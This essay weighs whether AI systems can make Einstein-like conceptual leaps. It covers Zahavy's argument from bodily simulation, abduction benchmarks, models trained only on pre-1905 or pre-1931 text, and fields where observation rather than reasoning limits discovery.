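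Zahavy argues that induction could not have led Einstein to the equivalence principle because Newton's theory left almost no error to correct. Astronomers blamed Mercury's odd orbit on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan, and a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have done the same. Deduction could not have produced the principle either, because it was a new premise. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached it by simulating what a body would feel, and that a language model has no such feelings to simulate.

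His proposed remedy is world models that an agent can act on. A video generator shows an apple falling because apples usually fall in its training videos. In an interactive simulation, an agent could cut the lift's cable and see what happens. *Einstein World Models* (2026) outlines such a system, in which a language model calls up short visual simulations while it reasons and treats each one as a hypothesis to inspect. The paper only proposes a design, so it doesn't show that the simulations would help.

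### How well the argument fits the history

Einstein had more evidence than Zahavy's summary suggests. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed equals the strength of gravity's pull on it, which is why everything falls at the same rate. Newton's theory fits this fact but leaves it as an unexplained coincidence. A learner that only minimized prediction error would have no reason to look for an explanation, but one that also preferred theories with fewer independent assumptions would.

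Mercury's orbit also gave Einstein an error signal, which helped him towards the end. Zahavy himself recounts that Einstein spent two years on a faulty version of the theory and abandoned it in 1915 partly because it failed to explain the orbit. On 18 November of that year, Einstein announced that his new equations gave the right orbit.

Zahavy answers the point about simplicity by arguing that a theory often looks simple only in hindsight. Adding a planet, Vulcan, is a smaller change than bending space, and a system that looked for short explanations might have settled on it. The warning is fair, because astronomers had discovered Neptune in 1846 by explaining another planet's irregular orbit the same way, so Vulcan was a reasonable guess. They needed telescope observations to rule it out.

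Einstein may not have needed to imagine the sensation of falling, because the central fact can also be deduced. If everything falls at the same rate, a bathroom scale that falls with you will read zero. Picturing the fall may have led him to notice this and take it seriously, which would make his bodily imagination a great help but not the only possible route. The equivalence principle also covers light, and nobody can feel how light moves in a falling lift. A simulation built on Newton's mechanics would have shown the objects falling together, but it couldn't have shown whether light bends, because that depends on the law at issue.

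In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) report another objection, from a writer they cite as Zheng-Xin, that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum theory. This shows that the equations can be derived without imagining a fall. It is weaker evidence about how they could have been discovered, because Feynman already knew the equations he was trying to reach and used a quantum theory that didn't exist in 1915.

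Balani and Panda's example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in separate amounts, E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. No bodily experience suggests this. They add that Planck had no data to guide him, only classical physics' absurd prediction of infinite energy. That is doubtful, because Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, classify Planck's early formula as one that fitted measurements before anyone had a principle to explain it. Planck is therefore a good example of a leap made without bodily experience, but not of one made without observations.

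*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a model that saw a diagram from the theory of gravitational waves, proposed that the diagram's central structure was the same as one cosmologists use to map invisible mass, and then checked the match. Farmer thinks a good diagram can reveal such a link to a reasoner without a body, even though people with bodies invented the diagram. One genuine case is enough to refute the claim that models can never find such links, but it can't show that they do so reliably, and Farmer doesn't claim that it does.

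### Testing machines on the jump

Today's models have trouble with abduction, but a lack of bodily experience doesn't seem to be the cause. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) secretly changed the rules of formal systems such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language for describing computation. Models often noticed a change but struggled to work out which rule was responsible, especially when several changes interacted. The lambda calculus contains nothing to see or feel, so missing senses can't explain this failure.

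*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) breaks the jump into four steps and tests the first two. When the stated constraints ruled out their usual answer, several models abandoned it and found the right one. Einstein did this too, but he also had to decide which constraints to impose, which the experiment did not test.

In another study, a model had plenty of data but still didn't learn a general law. Zahavy cites the study as Vafa and colleagues (2025), and one of the researchers, Sendhil Mullainathan, describes it in an article by the journalist 张佳欣 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. The team trained the model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It learned something useful about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law behind its predictions, they found a different wrong law for each solar system. Newton found his law with far fewer planets to study.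 The model failed because its prior didn't strongly favor one law that covered every case.

The results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with Zahavy's argument. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that the "experience" a mathematician draws on may be abstract, but he also says that every field needs the jump. If Claude's construction involved a jump, then language models can jump, and his argument depends entirely on the need for physical sensation. If it didn't, then two of the most famous problems in mathematics were solved without a jump, and the jump matters less than Zahavy thinks. Mullainathan takes a middle position on an earlier case, an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős that AI disproved in May 2026. He calls the result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced new abstractions, but says they were small and drew on ideas already in the literature.

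There is less evidence outside mathematics that reasoning can make up for missing data. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions by Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates hypotheses. These predictions are useful explanations within existing theories. In July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues sorted discoveries in physics by depth and found no case of AI producing a new mathematical framework on the scale of relativity.

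### A model that has never heard of Einstein

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a direct test of whether reasoning can make up for missing data. In one version, developers train a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version, in which the cutoff is 1901 and the model has to discover special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time.

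Special relativity is the cleaner test because most of the evidence was already available. Maxwell's equations gave light a fixed speed, which clashed with Newton's rule for adding speeds. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, and found none. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Hendrik Lorentz kept the idea of the ether by proposing that objects shrink in the direction they move, just enough to hide the Earth's motion. Einstein instead gave up the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone. Physicists already knew about the problem but were trying the wrong kind of solution, so reasoning limited their progress.

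According to the article on 虎嗅网, AI would fail to discover relativity because it would judge every new idea by the old texts and never question absolute time. The same was true of most physicists in 1901, even though they had bodies and excellent educations. This way of thinking may explain why such discoveries are rare, but it doesn't show that a machine can't make them.

Researchers have begun to build models for the test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then described experiments to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. 张佳欣 reports that it once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, however, imitating the style of old physics without following the reasoning, even though Hla also gave it the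 thought experiment with the lift. Zahavy thinks machines can't come up with that thought experiment but can do the reasoning that follows, so the failure suggests that this model is weak rather than that it lacks the faculty he describes.

The models are small. *GPT-1905*, a similar model whose training text ends just before Einstein's papers, has 3.29 billion parameters and trained on about 40 billion tokens, at least 500 times fewer than LeCun's estimate for a large language model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger one, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Its training text contained no modern computer code, and when they gave it examples, it managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In one case it replaced a plus sign with a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into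 one that decodes it.

Old text is also poor training material. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on machine scans of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies typed by people, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Misdated documents and modern footnotes also let in later knowledge. The talkie model should contain no information from after 1930, but it contains some about the United Nations. Such leaks could ruin the test, because a single sentence about curved space would reveal the answer.

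Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT but far below today's best. A model needs a lot of text to learn to reason well, and too little may survive from before the 1905 cutoff. A success would show that the pre-1905 record was sufficient, but the failures so far mostly show that current training methods need more data than Einstein did.

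### Where observation is the bottleneck

In mathematics, board games and much of programming, the rules determine the answer, so a system is limited by its reasoning and can practise without observing the world. Reasoning can also be the limit when the relevant facts about the world have already been recorded. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a case in which the clues were in libraries but nobody had put them together. Mark Humphries, a historian, asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. The model named a French aristocrat and located a travel journal of his that a 2014 dissertation had cited. Humphries then confirmed the match from the handwriting.

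Quantum gravity, the search for a theory that unites general relativity with quantum physics, is at the other end of the range. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page proposal that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. Other physicists' reactions were mixed. According to Science 2.0, the field already has several elaborate candidates, including string theory, and no experiment that favours one of them. A cleverer theorist could still find a contradiction in a candidate or work out a prediction that existing instruments could test. But if all the surviving theories agree on everything anyone has measured, more thought won't reveal which is true.

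Most of science falls between these cases. A system that reasons well can discard bad drug candidates before anybody makes them, but whether a new drug harms the liver after a year of use depends on facts about people that may not be in any record. Better reasoning can reduce the number of trials and make each one more informative, but somebody still has to give the drug to patients and observe them for a year.
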